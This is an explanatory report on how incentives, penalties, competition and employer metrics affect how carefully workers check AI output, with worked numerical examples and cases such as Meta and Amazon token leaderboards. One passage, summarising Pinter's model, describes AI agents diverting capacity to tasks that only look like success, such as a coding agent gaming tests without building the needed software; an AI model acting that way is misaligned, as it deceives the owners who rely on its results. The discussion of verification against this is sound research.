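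The fine needed to hold a worker's effort at 0.5 grows as the AI's errors become rarer. It has to be 500 when the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks and 5,000 when it errs once in 10,000. If only one error in ten is traced, each figure is ten times larger. A worker who can lose at most 100 will not make an effort above 100*p*, so even with perfect tracing, no fine can hold her effort at 0.5 once the AI errs less than once in 200 tasks. Courts can fine lawyers and regulators can take away licences, but a career also has a finite value. Long before fines reach that limit, a worker may refuse the job or demand extra pay for the risk. If the AI erred once in 100 tasks, each fine would cost her the wages from 133 tasks, and she would sometimes be fined even when she checked as carefully as the employer wanted.

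A fixed penalty can also stop producing any checks as errors become rarer. Under Lijo's threshold formula, with the same times for finding and fixing an error, a worker checks only if she would lose more than 510 minutes by missing an error when one draft in 100 is wrong, and more than 5,010 minutes when one in 1,000 is.

Firms that sell services face similar limits when they promise to compensate clients for errors. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that if a client can prove fault only half the time, the agreed damages must be twice the loss to cover it on average. Courts in England and the United States may refuse to enforce damages that are out of proportion to the client's legitimate interest. In Bauer's calibration for British legal research, the law allows a large enough multiple, but the provider's funds are limited, so the client's expected recovery is only €10,000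 on a loss of €12,500. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, uses these figures to illustrate how the rules interact, not to estimate their effects.

### When carelessness becomes easier

AI can make careful work more expensive to buy even if careless work fails as often as before. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who chooses between careful work, which always succeeds, and careless work, which sometimes does. The employer sees only the result and cannot pay less than zero. To get careful work, it must pay for success at least

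(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (chance that careless work fails)

Rarer failures shrink the denominator and raise the required pay, as in the contracting paradox. Fahn and colleagues focus on the numerator, assuming that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. This widens the gap in effort between the two, which also raises the required pay. Fahn and Li write elsewhere that AI lowers the cost of production but "raises the cost of motivation."

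Suppose careless work fails 20% of the time. Before AI, careful work costs the worker 3 and careless work costs her 2, so the employer must pay 1/0.2 = 5 for a success to make careful work worthwhile for her. AI then reduces these costs to 2.5 and 0.5, but the required pay rises to 2/0.2 = 10 because the gap between them has doubled. If a success is worth 15 to the employer, its profit from careful work falls from 10 to 5. If the worker's best alternative is worth 1.8 to her, the employer does better to accept careless work for a flat wage of 2.3, with an expected profit of 9.7. The worker's net gain falls from 2 to 1.8, so both sides are worse off than before AI. Banning AI may not prevent this, because workers can often use it unnoticed.

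The assumption about effort rests on indirect evidence, such as studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped weaker workers most. If AI saved as much effort on careful checking as on passable work, the gap would not widen.

The result also depends on the worker's other options. In the example, the employer would keep paying for careful work after AI arrived only if the worker could get more than 6.5 elsewhere, because it would then have to pay her well anyway and could make that pay depend on success. When jobs are scarce, her other options are worth less, and the employer is more likely to settle for careless work. Fahn and colleagues extend the model to a whole labour market, where lower profits from careful work lead firms to advertise fewer jobs, which weakens workers' options further. A poor job market can therefore reduce checking even if all workers are equally careful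 by nature and none loses a promotion to a careless rival.

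## How competition could favour the people who check least

Competition can lower the average level of checking in a firm even if nobody there changes how they work. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a firm employs fast workers like Burke and careful workers like Adams. In each period a fast worker finishes 12 tasks, 10% of them with an error, and a careful worker finishes 8, of which 2% contain one. The firm gives a point for every finished task. It traces each error to the person responsible with probability *π*, and a traced error costs that person *k* points. The average scores are

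fast worker: 12 − 1.2*kπ*

careful worker: 8 − 0.16*kπ*

Fast workers score higher when *kπ* is below 4/1.04, or about 3.85. If the firm traces one error in ten, careful workers score higher only if the penalty for a traced error is more than 38 points, which is more than a fast worker produces in three periods.

Now suppose that a traced error takes 10 points off a worker's score and the firm traces one in ten errors, so *kπ* = 1. Fast workers average 10.8 points and careful workers 7.84. After each period the firm refills all its places, giving each group a share in proportion to its total score. Fast workers start with 20% of the places. The table shows how their share changes, both in this case and if the firm traces half of all errors instead.

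| Periods completed | Fast workers' share, one error in ten traced | Fast workers' share, half of errors traced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% |
| 4 | 47% | 11% |
| 5 | 55% | 9% |

With weak tracing, the share of finished tasks with an error rises from 4.2% to 7.2%, although no worker has become less careful. The firm also finishes 16% more tasks, so its managers may think hiring has improved. With stronger tracing, the error rate falls to about 3%.

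The change is slower when turnover is lower. If the firm refilled only a tenth of its places each period, the fast workers' share under weak tracing would rise to about 23% after five periods instead of 55%.

### When only the highest scorers rise

Average scores decide the outcome in that example, but promotion often goes to a few people at the top, where luck matters more. Suppose the firm still traces only one error in ten but deducts 50 points for each one it traces. Careful workers now average 7.2 points and fast workers 6, but a fast worker has an 89% chance of getting through a period without a traced error. In a firm of 100 people with 20 fast workers, about 18 of them will finish with 12 points, which is more than any careful worker can score. If the firm promotes the ten highest scorers, all ten will almost certainly be fast workers.

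Tracing more errors and judging people on a longer record would help more than a harsher penalty. If the firm traced half of all errors, deducted 10 points for each and looked at five periods of work, the ratio between the two groups' average scores would stay the same. But only about four of the 20 fast workers would outscore a careful worker with a clean record.

Smaldino and McElreath found this pattern in their simulation of 100 research laboratories. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100. At the starting level of 75, a lab begins an investigation in 62.5% of the time steps and accepts 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. At the lowest level, it begins an investigation in every step and accepts 67% of false hypotheses. In each step, one of the older labs closes. Of ten labs chosen at random, the one most successful at publishing then founds a new lab, which copies its methods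 with small variations. Over the course of the simulation, effort fell to the lowest level.

The researchers then made a lab lose 100 times the value of a publication whenever another lab failed to replicate its finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. The researchers found the reason using a simplified model with only careful and careless labs. Frequent replication could make careful labs better off on average, but some careless labs escaped detection and had the highest scores.

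*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reported an independent version of the simulation and identified a coding error in the original. With the error corrected, labs did more and more replications, until for a brief period they did almost nothing else. Because journals in the model accepted every replication, labs put less and less effort into them. Once effort had fallen far enough, new findings became more rewarding again, and the simulation ended with the same outcome as the original. An employer who gives people credit for the number of checks they perform might get careless checks for a similar reason.

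These results apply to AI output only by analogy, and one difference probably makes the pressure weaker in a law firm. A careless lab in the simulation works faster and also gets more publishable results, because false discoveries look like real ones. About 68% of its tests of new hypotheses come out positive, against 12.5% for a lab at the starting effort. Burke files his briefs sooner, but an invented case seldom makes a brief more valuable to the partners. Smaldino and McElreath still expect their conclusion to hold if lower effort only makes a lab faster. They also note that scientists' careers depend on more than the number of publications, and that colleagues' esteem, for example, can favour good work.

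In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) ran a version of the simulation in which random audits worked better than replication. Without audits, 0.2% of runs avoided the collapse in effort. When auditors occasionally examined a lab's whole record, covering 1.35% of all papers, 71% of runs avoided it. When the audits covered 1.94%, 95% of runs did.

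The audits worked mostly because labs responded to them by raising their effort. Barnett and colleagues assumed that an audited lab would do this, along with the lab it came from and the labs it had founded. Nearly every run of the simulation collapsed when audits only closed the worst labs, but 90% avoided collapse when audits only raised effort and closed no labs. Raising effort by 1 point after each audit prevented collapse in every run, while raising it by 10 did so in only 9%, because labs that became much more careful published less and lost out to their rivals. Audits also failed completely when all labs started with low effort. This suggests that an employer should start tracing errors before carelessness is common, but the simulation cannot show whether real people would respond to audits as the researchers assumed.

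Competition can also favour care without audits. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, labs could spend effort on finding hypotheses that were more likely to be true. Careless science remained a possible outcome, but over a broad range of assumptions, the simulated field moved to good science from most starting points. This did not happen when labs were given equally strong hypotheses without effort. By a loose analogy, competition could favour Adams if reading the cited cases also gave her better arguments, which partners and clients would notice. She would not gain this advantage from a tool that improved everyone's drafts without extra effort.

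### Paying for what is easy to count

In all these examples, somebody rewards volume. An employer who can count briefs but cannot observe checking might do better not to reward the count at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this is so for a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the burden of the work depends only on her total attention across the tasks, rewarding one task more strongly draws attention away from the rest. One of their examples is a production worker on piece rates, who may increase output at the expense of quality if only volume is easy to measure.

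Suppose Adams has eight hours, and her firm would like her to draft for six and check for two. If the firm pays for each draft and cannot see her checks, every hour she moves from checking to drafting raises her pay. On a fixed salary, she gains nothing by checking less. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention.

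A fixed salary removes a reason to skip checks without adding a reason to make them, so it works only if Adams is willing to do some careful work for its own sake or because the firm asked her to. It also does little if partners still base promotions on the number of briefs, because the hope of promotion then rewards volume. A usage target, which rewards people for how much they use AI, could have the same effect.

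Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks into another, with weaker ones. A firm could pay one lawyer a bonus for drafts and another a salary for checking them. Checking thoroughly would then not take the second lawyer away from drafts of her own. Their model is about how one worker divides her attention, so it describes adaptation, not selection. They wrote long before generative AI, but the conflict they describe between volume and quality is close to the one Burke faces.

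### Rivalry and steeper prizes

A firm that promotes one associate in ten is running a contest, in which each person's reward depends on how everyone else performs. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which people can use AI. Each contestant divides effort between creative work and routine work. The contestant's average performance is

*μ* = *ν*(*a*, *θ*) + *ξ*(*b*; *γ*)

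Creative effort *a* achieves more for contestants with greater ability *θ*. Routine effort *b* achieves the same whatever the contestant's ability, and achieves more as AI capability *γ* rises. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only performance. Contestants gain something from performing well even without a prize, and they also receive a prize that depends on their rank.

Qiu and colleagues compare what each contestant does with what they would do without prizes. The weakest contestants respond to competition by adding only routine effort. The researchers call this performance manipulation, because it raises the score without providing more of what the organiser wants. Slightly stronger contestants do some creative work they would otherwise not have done, and those in the middle of the range do more of both routine and creative work. But if AI becomes capable enough, everyone relies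 entirely on routine effort, and the organiser can no longer tell from the results who is able.

The researchers tested parts of the model on nearly 1,500 scripts from 28 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions. A language model counted the creative and routine techniques in each script. After adjustment for differences between contests, expert coders' scripts contained about 0.4 more creative techniques than other contestants' scripts, which averaged about 0.9. Both groups used about 13 routine techniques per script. The experts' final scores were 3.6 percentage points higher.

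These figures fit the assumption that creative work distinguishes able people, but they do not measure the effect of rivalry, because every script came from a contest. The contests ran between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the figures do not cover contestants who had strong AI. Contestants published their code for only about 3% of entries, and those who did may not be typical.

The model applies to checking only by analogy, and by that analogy competition could either increase or reduce checking. Qiu and colleagues list "verifying legal citations" as routine work, which competition increases in the model. If a court or partner marks down a brief for every false citation, competition could lead weak lawyers to check citations more. The model supports the worry about careless work only if checking resembles creative effort in the model, which the employer wants but which AI does little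 to speed up and people can replace with something easier.

They also find that fewer people manipulate their scores when prizes are steeper. Prizes become steeper when every step up the ranking brings at least as large a gain as before. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3. Steeper prizes lead everyone to aim for a higher score, and because routine effort has diminishing returns, more of the weaker contestants need creative effort as well. On this account, a firm that made promotion more valuable would get better work from more people. However, those who still rely on routine effort alone do at least as much of it as before, because they too aim higher. The Kaggle analysis did not examine whether steeper prizes had these effects.

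Smaldino and McElreath's simulation suggests the opposite, since large rewards for the top few favoured careless labs. The two models differ in how care affects the score. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the effort that the organiser wants always raises performance, whereas in the simulation care slows a lab down and helps mainly when someone traces an error. A bigger prize gives Adams and her rivals a reason to check if her partners read the briefs closely enough to notice better work, but a reason to hurry if the partners mostly count briefs.

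### One price for careful and careless work

Careful people may also leave because nobody pays for the extra cost of their work. In Cao's model, buyers who find inspection too expensive pay the same price for work that rests on long human learning and for work that only resembles it. The price reflects the average value:

price = *λ* × (value of better work) + (1 − *λ*) × (value of worse work)

where *λ* is the share of better work on the market. Suppose a carefully checked report is worth $1,000 to a client, an unchecked one is worth $600, and 80% of reports are checked. The client pays $920. If it costs $900 to produce a checked report, careful firms can just stay in business. If their share falls to 70%, the price falls to $880 and they lose money on every report. As they leave, the price falls further, towards $600, and a firm that can produce unchecked reports for $500 still makes a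 profit. Economists call this adverse selection. If some careful firms have lower costs than others, the most expensive leave first and the decline is more gradual.

The process could stop before careful firms disappear. As careless reports become more common, clients have more to gain from finding them, and some may start to inspect. But Cao argues that once the share of better work falls far enough, the gain from inspection declines, because there is little good work left to find. Cao's model directly covers an evaluator's decision to inspect, but its producers differ in how much they have learned, so it applies only by analogy to differences in how much producers check AI output.

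Cao sorts several fields by how far inspection has declined. Doctors still review AI drafts because patients could be harmed, and lawyers do so because they could be sanctioned. In academic publishing, the volume of papers overwhelms reviewers, while online platforms reward attention regardless of who or what produced the work. A field report on submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, found fabricated citations in at least 50 of the 300 papers it examined. Three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed them. This is evidence of weak checking by both authors and reviewers, but it does not show that careful researchers have left the field or that careless ones have risen.

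### Selection among firms

A firm may know that its AI output needs checking and still profit by skipping the check, because other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a check costs $300 and would prevent errors that cost $700 on average, of which the firm bears $200 and others bear $500. The firm gains $100 by not checking, but the firm and the others together lose $400. The $500 is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision or could not see what they were buying.

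*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models this choice directly, for individual firms and for the whole economy. A firm deploys AI without checking its output when its own expected loss from failure is smaller than the cost of checking. The total amount of harmful unchecked work is

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

where *L* is the amount of work that AI does, *s* is the share that people can afford to check and *τ* measures how closely the AI follows what people want, from 0 to 1. Suppose AI does 1,000 tasks, people can check 600 of them and *τ* is 0.9. Then *X* is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. If AI does 2,000 tasks and people can still check only 600, *X* rises to 0.1 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 140. Doubling the work more than triples the harm, even though the AI is no less reliable. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out that firms might check the most dangerous tasks first, which would reduce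 the harm.

Firms that skip checks can also take business from firms that check. In the example with the $300 check, a careless firm can charge up to $100 less per report than a careful one and still earn as much profit. Clients who bear the $500 loss and can tell the firms apart will pay the extra $100. If they cannot tell, or if strangers bear the loss, the cheaper firm wins customers and may grow while the careful one shrinks.

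Repeat business gives clients a way to punish careless firms without inspecting every report. Suppose a client plans to order 50 reports, one after another, and will leave for good on discovering a serious error. A firm earns $200 on a report it checks and $300 on one it does not. Checked reports never drive the client away, but one unchecked report in twenty contains a serious error, and the client discovers half of these errors. A firm that checks nothing then sells about 29 of the 50 reports on average and earns about $8,600, while a firm that checks every report sells all 50 and earns $10,000.

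If the client discovers only one error in ten, the careless firm sells about 44 reports and earns about $13,300. A careless firm also earns more than a careful one if the client wants only five reports, about $1,400 compared with $1,000, even if the client discovers half the errors. Reputation therefore protects careful firms best where clients stay for a long time and errors come to light before they leave. The protection would be stronger if other clients heard about an error, since the firm would lose more than one customer.

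*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also gives a reason competition might come to favour firms that check. As AI makes drafts and code cheap for everyone, firms can still charge for results they are willing to guarantee. Catalini, Hui and Wu, who wrote the paper, expect some firms to sell such guarantees and accept liability for failures. A firm that pays for its own errors has a reason to find them first. The paper also calls for liability rules that make firms bear more of the harm from unchecked work, so that careful firms do not lose out to reckless ones. The model contains no estimate of how strong either pressure is.

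Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, concludes that competing firms do not always check too little. In Pinter's model, the owners of firms assign computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to a task that only looks like success. For example, a coding agent might spend its effort on passing tests without producing the software that the firm needs. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes diversion less rewarding for the agents. Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once, and no single owner takes that risk fully into account.

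Pinter finds that owners "do not necessarily buy too little" verification. When every firm verifies more, its AI agents do more useful work, so firms compete harder for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which gives the agents more reason to divert capacity and partly undoes the benefit. Without shared risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms verified a little less than they choose to. When firms do share a risk, more verification also makes the common loss less likely, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

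The result changes if firms pay for the extra verification by buying less AI capacity. Better control then makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while the agents divert less. If all firms shifted a small part of their spending from AI capacity to verification, the risk of a common loss would fall and people would be better off. Pinter derives this for small changes in a one-sector economy.

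The owners in Pinter's model also bear much of the loss from diversion, through lower output, whereas a firm whose errors mostly harm other people has less reason to pay for checks. The model concerns owners who control AI agents, so it applies only by analogy to lawyers who check briefs. The comparable step for a law firm would be to buy fewer AI drafts and spend the money on checking the rest.

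## What employers reward, and what workers report

In 2025 and 2026, several large employers began to count how much their staff used AI, which, unlike the number of briefs a lawyer files, is not something clients pay for. Others pushed for speed, and one law firm gave its juniors credit for time spent learning the tools. There is no sign that any of these employers measured how carefully people checked the output.

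| Employer | What counted | Did quality count? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, staff leaderboard | Amount of AI use | No | Its creator closed it in April 2026 |
| Meta, performance reviews | "AI-driven impact" | Yes, alongside speed and use | Meta ruled out usage counts in September 2026 |
| Amazon, Kirorank leaderboard | Activity on an AI coding platform | No | Amazon closed it but still tracks AI use |
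| Microsoft, internal ranking | Amount of AI use | No | It began in January 2026 |
| KPMG, annual reviews | Progress on the firm's AI objectives | Depends on the objectives | It began with the 2026 reviews |
| Shoosmiths, firm-wide bonus | One million prompts | No | Staff met the target and the firm paid |
| Ropes & Gray, training credit | Time spent learning AI tools | No, the credit is for time | The firm extended it from the US to Europe |

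### Rewards for using AI

AI models process text in small units called tokens, each about four characters long. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a leaderboard that tracked how many tokens more than 85,000 Meta employees used. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, which would cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

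Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their token totals, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, that engineers at Meta said people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it. Meta said it had not asked for the removal.

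Meta's official policy gave quality more weight. The company told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Managers then judged how well people used AI to speed up their work and improve their code, and this could affect promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Some employees objected that this would hurt specialists whose work benefited little from AI. Meta also tracked token use along with hundreds of other performance measures, and some staff concluded that high use would earn them a good rating, according to Long, in the Chinese news outlet *Wallstreetcn*.

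In September 2026, two Meta executives told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". They asked managers to look at the quality and speed of people's work and the difficulty of the problems they took on. Meta calls this a clarification and denies that it ever used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews, but some employees disagree, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026).

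Meta had reasons to change course that were unrelated to checking. Zhang, also in *Wallstreetcn*, reports that the company expected its staff's AI use to cost billions of dollars in 2026. AI agents were already helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, so it had little left to gain by encouraging wider use.

Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and its Kirorank leaderboard scored staff on their activity. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon told employees their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but that several suspected managers watched it anyway. Some employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to raise their scores. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* quotes one employee describing "so much pressure to use these tools".

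Amazon closed Kirorank in May 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. In an October memo, the company called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures but told staff they could still use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about careers and performance. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that Amazon did not say in the memo whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

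Amazon defended the figures by saying they correlate well with results that matter. That correlation could hold whether or not heavy users check their work. Teams that use AI most may deliver more because AI helps them, because more capable teams adopted it first or because they spend less time on review. Amazon also told engineers that if AI does not help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". This may reassure engineers who work without AI, but it is less reassuring to those who use AI and are slow because they check the results.

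An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they inflate their token counts to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asks AI questions they could answer faster by reading the documentation, and has it build prototypes that nobody will use. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected level of AI spending and let them look up their colleagues' spending, so many of them aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

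The software company Shopify also had a leaderboard, but renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering talks to the heaviest users about what they are doing, which makes pointless use harder to hide. Even so, Shopify's chief executive has complained about "slop grenades", his term for AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

Most of the behaviour these employees describe is waste rather than weak checking. A prototype that its author throws away, for example, puts no errors into a product. The closest evidence of weak checking is second-hand. A Meta developer told Gergely that careless use of AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages.

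*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, a research programme on software teams, gives arguments for and against leaderboards. About 30% of developers have little or no trust in AI output, and a leaderboard can encourage them to experiment. It can also help a company find skilled users who can teach others. But Conaway predicts that developers under pressure to maximise output will become more willing to accept poor code without rigorous review. A token target could also have the opposite effect, because developers can use up tokens by asking an AI agent to test code or look for mistakes in it.

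The model by Huang and colleagues suggests that a usage target could do harm by leading people to delegate work they would have done better by hand. A worker gets the same bonus for using AI whether or not she checks the output, so the bonus does not change how much she checks if she already delegates. But a bonus above 0.4 would be enough to make the poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8 start delegating, and the institution's utility would fall from 7.2 to 4.9 even before it paid the bonus.

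The British law firm Shoosmiths set a target for the whole firm instead of ranking individuals. Staff would share £1 million if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot in a year, according to City AM's *Law firm Shoosmiths ties bonuses to AI usage*. Global Legal Post's *Shoosmiths to offer £1m firmwide bonus pot* quotes the chief executive as saying that what mattered was "how well we use it". But the bonus depended only on the number of prompts, so a request to draft a contract counted as much as a request to find mistakes in one.

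The pressure on each person was probably mild. The reward was 1% of salary, or £500 for someone who earned £50,000. The firm expected to pass its target comfortably if each person entered four prompts per working day, or roughly 900 a year. That is less than a thousandth of the target, so one lawyer's prompts were unlikely to decide whether everyone received the bonus. A lawyer who preferred to work by hand could do so and still expect to receive it.

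KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, announced that its performance reviews in 2026 would assess how well staff had met its AI objectives, and it was already tracking their use of tools such as Copilot, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* (2025). The effect on checking would depend on the objectives. An objective to document how they checked Copilot's figures would give auditors credit for care, but an objective to use Copilot every day would not.

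### Rewards for speed and for learning

Pressure for speed affects checking more directly, because checking takes time. By May 2025, some Amazon teams of about a dozen developers had shrunk by half but still had to deliver as much code, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. One engineer said a website feature that used to take a few weeks often had to be ready within a few days. Under a deadline like that, even someone who wants to check thoroughly may have to stop early.

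The pressure can also come from colleagues. An Amazon employee told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that anyone who wrote documents without AI while teammates used it would end up in the company's performance-management system "for failing to keep up". A product manager there described a written document as "basically just a box to check now" and was unsure how much its quality mattered. These are individual impressions and may not be typical of Amazon.

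In January 2026, Meta introduced a review system that emphasizes output more than effort, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). The best performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more. In a law firm with such a system, the hour Adams spends checking would count as effort rather than output.

The American law firm Ropes & Gray rewards learning instead. It lets junior lawyers use 20% of their billable hours to experiment with AI, according to City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit*. For someone with an annual target of 1,800 hours, that would be 360 hours. Participants test the firm's tools, try new ways of working on client matters and receive training and mentoring.

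Lawyers who have spent time learning how a tool fails should find its mistakes faster. In Huang and colleagues' example, enough of this training would lead Burke to start checking the tool's output. But if the partners still promoted people for the number of briefs they filed, he would also have a reason to use his training to produce drafts faster.

### The missing evidence on careers

Rewards select for certain workers only if they affect who stays and who is promoted. Meta's policy came close to meeting this condition, because AI use could influence promotion. But nobody appears to have published data on who was promoted under the policy, or on whether those people checked AI output more or less than their colleagues. No study appears to have linked how carefully people check AI output to whether employers later hire, promote or dismiss them.

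Evidence that employers pay more for AI skills would not fill this gap. Adams and Burke could both list the same tool on their CVs, and a wage premium for knowing it would not distinguish between them.

A hiring experiment could separate the two. Researchers could show recruiters pairs of otherwise similar candidates, one who completed 12 tasks in a trial week without checking them and another who completed eight and recorded the checks. The recruiters' choices would show how much output they would give up for checked work. If the candidates differed only in whether they used AI, the experiment would measure recruiters' attitudes to AI rather than how much they value checking.

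The people who make these decisions may see less need for checking than their staff do. Charter, a company that studies work, surveyed 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees, according to Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*. A partner who trusts AI that much might think the hour Adams spends checking is wasted. But a partner can trust AI without rewarding people who skip checks.

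### Penalties for using AI

Using AI can also damage a worker's standing. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker reported six studies of this effect in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. Five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person with real money at stake. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. In the sixth study, academic supervisors assessed real work by their graduate students.

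*Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an experiment in which supervisors who knew whether an employee had used AI decided whether to trust the employee's report. They were not judging the report's quality. They trusted the employee 68% of the time when the employee had worked without AI, and only 24% of the time when the employee had used it. Tangermann concludes that using AI hurts workers' chances of promotion, but the experiment measured trust, not promotions. A manager might distrust Burke's reports and still promote him because he produces so many.

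Blizovsky (2026), writing in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*, reports that the penalty appeared even when the employer allowed AI. When the employer explicitly encouraged AI, the penalty was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although a small penalty may have remained.

Schilke and Reimann suggested in 2025 that people who disclose their use of AI may lose other people's trust by doing so, as Schilke (2026) recounts. Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* reports a study of emails from managers, in which 83% of respondents rated the managers as sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40% when it had helped a lot.

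These penalties fall on careful and careless users alike. If Adams tells a partner that she drafted a brief with AI, he may trust it less even though she opened every case it cites. If she says nothing, he will probably treat it as her own work. Suppose the figures of 68% and 24% applied to her, and a partner who discovered hidden use would not trust the brief at all. Hiding her use of AI would still give her a better chance of being trusted, unless the chance of discovery was above about 65%.

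Hiding her use of AI would also make checking harder. She could not ask a colleague to look for invented cases without explaining why the brief might contain any, or record an hour spent checking an AI draft when she was supposed to have written the brief herself. The partner who reviewed the brief would not know to look for the kinds of mistakes AI makes. If he did find a false citation, he might blame her research, and the firm would learn nothing about how often the tool fails. But a penalty for using AI can also reduce errors, because some people will avoid the tool.

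Consulting firms without an AI policy may lose some of the technology's benefits because staff and employer have different interests and the employer cannot see what staff do. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) concluded this from a survey experiment on ChatGPT in legal, audit and advisory roles. They also studied mandatory disclosure of AI use, which could help a reviewer decide what to look for. But workers may not comply if they expect a manager to hold it against them. According to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers found that mistrust of an organisation discourages its workers from being open about using AI.

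### What workers say about their own checking

Resume Now, a company that helps people write CVs, asked American workers how often they review AI output. Allwork.Space's *One in Three Workers Skip Reviewing AI Output, Putting Accuracy at Risk* (2026) gives these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Review it every time | 40% |
| Review it most of the time | 25% |
| Review it only when something seems off | 17% |
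| Trust it as it is | 18% |

The headline figure of 35% who rarely or only occasionally review AI output combines the last two groups. People who review output when something seems off may catch a strange total in a spreadsheet, but they will miss an invented case with a plausible name. Those who trust the output as it is may miss both.

Allwork.Space doesn't give the sample size or the exact wording of the questions, and it is unclear who answered. In the same survey, 25% said they used AI openly with their team and 15% said they used it without telling a manager, a total of 40%, yet 52% said AI played some role in their working week. The answers about reviewing add up to 100%, so they may cover only people who use AI or include people who were guessing what they would do.

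The word "review" is also ambiguous. Burke skims every draft for style before he files it, so he could truthfully say that he reviews AI output every time. Other workers may exaggerate how careful they are, because few like to admit that they pass on work they have not read. Both problems would make 40% an overestimate of the share of people who look for errors every time.

The 35% figure does not necessarily mean that a third of workers are careless. Someone who asks AI to suggest titles for a staff newsletter loses little by using them unchecked. To judge whether people check too little, researchers would need to ask about a particular task, such as the last document they sent to a client, and what they did to check it, such as opening the cited sources. Even then, the answers would describe people's effort, not how many errors they missed.

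Several organisations that run these surveys also sell related products or advice. Visier, which has surveyed workers about how they present their AI skills, sells software for analysing workforces. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, worked with the University of Melbourne on a 2025 study by Gillespie and Lockey. *When Workers Trust Neither The Boss Nor The Algorithm* (Stevenin and Goudey, 2026), an article about trust at work, cites that study. A commercial interest can affect which questions a survey includes and which result becomes the headline, though it does not make an answer false.

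### Job insecurity

*Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports a Visier survey of 1,000 American workers in which 48% admitted exaggerating their use of AI or their expertise in it, and 45% felt under pressure to use it. Their main concerns included possible job losses (24%), higher expectations of their performance (13%) and fewer chances to advance (12%). Visier's head of research said exaggeration was more likely where employers required people to use AI or seemed to judge them on it.

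Workers may therefore overstate their use of AI to one employer and hide it from another. An employer who relies on their reports will have a poor idea of which work came from AI and needs checking. Usage logs are not much better if people inflate them. The Microsoft engineer who ran up token counts was fairly new to the company and worried about job security. Employees at Meta had a more concrete reason to worry, since the company cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026 as part of its shift to AI, according to Zhang.

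Fear of losing a job could make people check AI output more carefully or less. Burke might check more if he thought one false citation would get him dismissed, or less if he thought he would be dismissed for falling behind. Much depends on which problem his employer would notice first. An employer can notice low output within a week, but may take months to find an error, or never find it. An insecure worker who has to choose may therefore put speed ahead of checking.

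Insecurity can also make people less willing to help one another. Conaway describes reports of developers who kept their best prompts and methods to themselves to outperform colleagues. If people also keep quiet about the mistakes they have seen AI make, others will have to discover those mistakes themselves.

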